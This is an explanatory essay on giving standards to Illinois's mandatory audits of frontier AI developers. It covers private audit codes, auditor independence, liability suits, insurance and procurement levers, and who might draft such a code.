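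Among American accountants, "generally accepted auditing standards" normally means the rules for auditing financial statements. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), a private body, writes them for companies whose shares are not publicly traded. They don't cover how many test results to sample, which engineers to interview or how to tell whether a company ran a dangerous-capability test properly. A private code could specify all this. If most auditors used it, there would be a good argument that it counts as the "best practices" in the statute, without another vote by the Illinois legislature.

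A private code could also supply the criteria, if developers promised in their frameworks to follow it. Financial accounting is the model for this. The SEC has recognised the standards of the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body, since 1973, and auditors check public companies' accounts against them. The SEC can overrule the board. Since 2002 public companies have had to pay a fee to support the board, so it does not depend on donations from the companies that use its standards. Illinois has given no official a comparable power to recognise or overrule a code, so if several AI audit codes appeared, a developer could choose an auditor who used the least demanding one.

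There is also no recognised profession to do the work. Illinois requires auditors to be competent but provides no licence, registry or disciplinary board for them (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*). Accounting firms know how to check a company against written controls but have little experience with frontier models. Specialist evaluators have that experience, but many have research relationships with developers. Malackowski and Malackowski, who founded a company that sells AI assurance, write that the law forbids such relationships. This overstates the law, which bars only a financial interest, and an unpaid research project might not count as one.

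The AI audits that companies promised in the White House accord have the same gap. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who is qualified to assess a developer or what makes an assessor independent. A firm could help design a company's controls and later certify them, or agree to leave the largest risks out of its review. Desai would require assessors to disclose their business relationships, publish their methods and accept outside review. Her firm provides such assessments and would probably gain from strict qualifications, but the conflict of interest she describes is real.

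*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the most developed proposal for filling these gaps. It defines four levels of assurance. At the first, which is about the best current practice achieves, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mostly assesses particular systems. At the second, the auditor sees more confidential material, takes less on trust and examines the whole company. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the leading companies and considers the third and fourth impossible for now.

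A code could use these levels to define "checks" in the sample clause more exactly. It might require a level-two audit each year, with an extra review after a major release or a serious incident. Brundage and colleagues would also let auditors choose their own measures, which would make it harder for a company to get a clean report by setting its danger thresholds too high.

Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body to supervise the auditors. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They modelled it on the board that has inspected the auditors of American public companies since the Enron scandal.

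Accountants have started on a smaller version of the task. The AICPA and a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), have combined a standard review of a company's security controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The service is being piloted and is expected to launch fully in early 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy. AIUC also updates its standard every quarter, according to the accounting firm Sensiba. This standard is for businesses that sell or use agents, so an Illinois auditor could not use it to judge whether a developer had managed catastrophic risk properly.

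The general standards underneath it change more slowly. AICPA (2026) announced in February that its standards board would seek comment on new rules for examinations other than financial audits, partly to cover emerging subjects. The comment period closed on June 30, and the board was still discussing the responses in August, according to Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2*. Illinois auditors will probably need both stable rules on independence and evidence and frequently updated rules on testing models.

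### Evidence in a negligence suit

A private code can affect a court case even if no state adopts it. Someone who sues for negligence has to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. A respected code helps show what reasonable care involves.

The Illinois Supreme Court accepted this kind of evidence in *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965). An 18-year-old had broken his leg playing college football, and doctors amputated it after the hospital failed to deal with an over-tight cast. The court let the jury consider the Joint Commission's accreditation standards, state regulations and the hospital's own bylaws as evidence of what the hospital should have done, though none of them was conclusive. A plaintiff could use a private AI code and a developer's published framework in much the same way.

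Lawyers tried to keep the Model Rules out of such cases. The 1983 drafters wrote that a violation should not give anyone an automatic right to sue or create a presumption that the lawyer had breached a legal duty, and that the rules were "not designed to be a basis for civil liability". They worried that opponents would use the rules as weapons in litigation. Many courts admitted the rules as evidence anyway. In 2002 the ABA kept the disclaimer but added that a violation "may be evidence of breach of the applicable standard of conduct". AI developers would probably want a similar disclaimer in their code, but courts would probably still admit the code as evidence.

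Illinois's AI law leaves room for these suits. Under the bill that the General Assembly passed, victims cannot sue simply because a developer broke the act, but they keep whatever rights they had under other law. A victim could therefore argue that any careful developer would have had an audit. Causation would be harder to prove, because the victim would have to show that an auditor would have found the problem and that the company would then have fixed it.

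A clean audit would help a developer's defence but not guarantee its success. In 1932 a federal appeals court held a tug company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tug owners supplied them. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Doctors usually have more protection, because courts judge them by the accepted practice of their profession. Sharma would give licensed AI engineers the same protection, and thinks courts would refuse it without a licensing system.

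The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, has drafted two model bills on liability. Under one, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a frontier model would count as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. Courts deciding whether a model was defective would consider the developer's safety protocols and whether its testing was sufficiently independent, but following a voluntary standard would "not by itself defeat liability". Developers would have to keep records of their tests for at least six years, and a court could draw an adverse inference if the records were missing. The sample audit clause would be useful evidence for either side under this bill.

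*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) summarises a bill, published in July, that would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes. Victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect, so a developer with a perfect audit record would owe the same damages as one that had never hired an auditor. The threshold is at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The full text classifies frontier development as "abnormally dangerous", a legal category that also covers blasting with explosives (Future of Life Institute, 2026).

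The institute argues that strict liability gives developers a strong reason to make models safe before release, and that victims cannot prove carelessness when the evidence is inside the company. Both arguments are good, but a developer can pay only as much as it owns, and a large enough catastrophe would cost more. Mandatory audits would still be worth having under strict liability, because they might prevent harm that no company could afford to compensate.

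### Insurers and government buyers

Insurers can require an audit without any legislation. In 1894, when faulty wiring was burning down buildings, an insurance investigator opened a laboratory in Chicago to test electrical equipment. Malackowski and Malackowski recount that it became Underwriters Laboratories, whose founders did not accept a manufacturer's word as evidence of safety. Insurers had reason to care about the results because they paid for fire damage.

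AIUC is attempting something similar for AI agents by offering certification, audits and insurance together, according to the assessment firm Schellman. An insurer that wrote the sample clause into its policies could refuse to cover a developer that had no yearly audit, or charge it more. If the insurer later revised the clause, the new version would apply when the developer renewed its policy, and nobody could object that a legislature had delegated its power.

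Insurance works less well for frontier developers because the risks are so large. Insurers can price ordinary losses from a faulty agent, but they have no record of AI catastrophes and would probably cap or exclude cover for them. Large developers may also be rich enough to go without cover. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle insurers' outstanding requests to exclude AI risks, and to require frontier companies that sell to them to carry explicit AI cover.

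Government buyers could also demand the audit directly. The US government already does this for cloud computing through FedRAMP, which generally requires providers to get an independent security assessment before federal agencies use their services. California could start from N-5-26, an executive order on AI procurement standards that the AI Law Wiki dates to March 2026. A state could add the sample clause to its contracts, then sue a supplier that broke the clause or stop buying from that supplier.

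A purchasing condition might be the route most likely to survive a federal law that overrides state AI regulation. Courts often treat a state as a customer, not a regulator, when it buys something, although Congress can restrict its choices and the condition has to relate to the purchase. But a state can only threaten to buy elsewhere, and most developers could afford to lose one state's contracts. Several large states together, or the federal government, would have much more influence.

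### Who could draft the code

A drafter needs to understand frontier AI, be independent of the companies, and have some way to reach legislators. None of the likely candidates is strong in all three respects.

| Possible drafter | Knowledge of frontier AI | Independence from developers | Access to state legislators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Law Commission | Low | High | Very good |
| Frontier Model Forum | Very high | Low | Good, through its members |
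| Auditors' groups | Strong on audits, weaker on models | Medium, since developers would pay auditors | Good |
| Future of Life Institute | Medium | High | Mixed |

The Uniform Law Commission has the best access to state legislatures, because states appoint its members and many of those members help get its acts introduced. It has so far taken little interest in frontier safety. Its *Study Committees* page lists committees on state governments' use of AI, neural data, and children's safety online, but none on the companies that train frontier models. A study committee only recommends whether to start a draft. The commission then normally debates any draft at two or more annual meetings, so a project that began in 2027 would probably not reach legislatures before 2030.

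The Frontier Model Forum has the opposite strengths. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023 to work on safety together, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Its members know the most about testing frontier models, and they have lobbyists in the main state capitals. But they would be writing a code that they would have to obey, and any joint limits on releases would carry antitrust risk until a state adopted them. An independent drafter could still use the Forum's technical papers.

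Auditors have relevant experience, because the AICPA and the national association of state accountancy boards already publish a model law for accountants that most states have used in some form. The two bodies have done for accountants much of what the ABA did for lawyers. Auditors would need help from AI specialists such as METR or AVERI. They would also profit from every audit they made compulsory, which gives them a reason to favour frequent audits and to avoid offending the developers who pay for them.

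The Future of Life Institute is independent of developers and has already published model bills with a blank for the state's name. But it campaigns for strict regulation, so legislators who want to attract AI companies may not trust its drafts. They can turn instead to the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group whose members include state legislators and businesses. The ALEC (2026) toolkit contains a Right to Compute Act and a Model State Artificial Intelligence Act, the latter under a heading about building expertise and removing regulatory barriers.

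Ball's draft shows that one well-informed person can also produce a usable text. It would require frameworks to include criteria for stopping the training or deployment of a model, which SB 53 does not require. Developers would still choose their own criteria.

The best arrangement would probably be a partnership like the one between the Uniform Law Commission and the American Law Institute that produced the Uniform Commercial Code. Independent evaluators and auditors could write the technical standards, with evidence from developers, and the commission could draft the statute that made them binding. But the first mandatory audits in Illinois start in 2028, about two years before the commission could be expected to finish. Auditors will have to agree on working methods before then, and later drafters will probably start from those methods.
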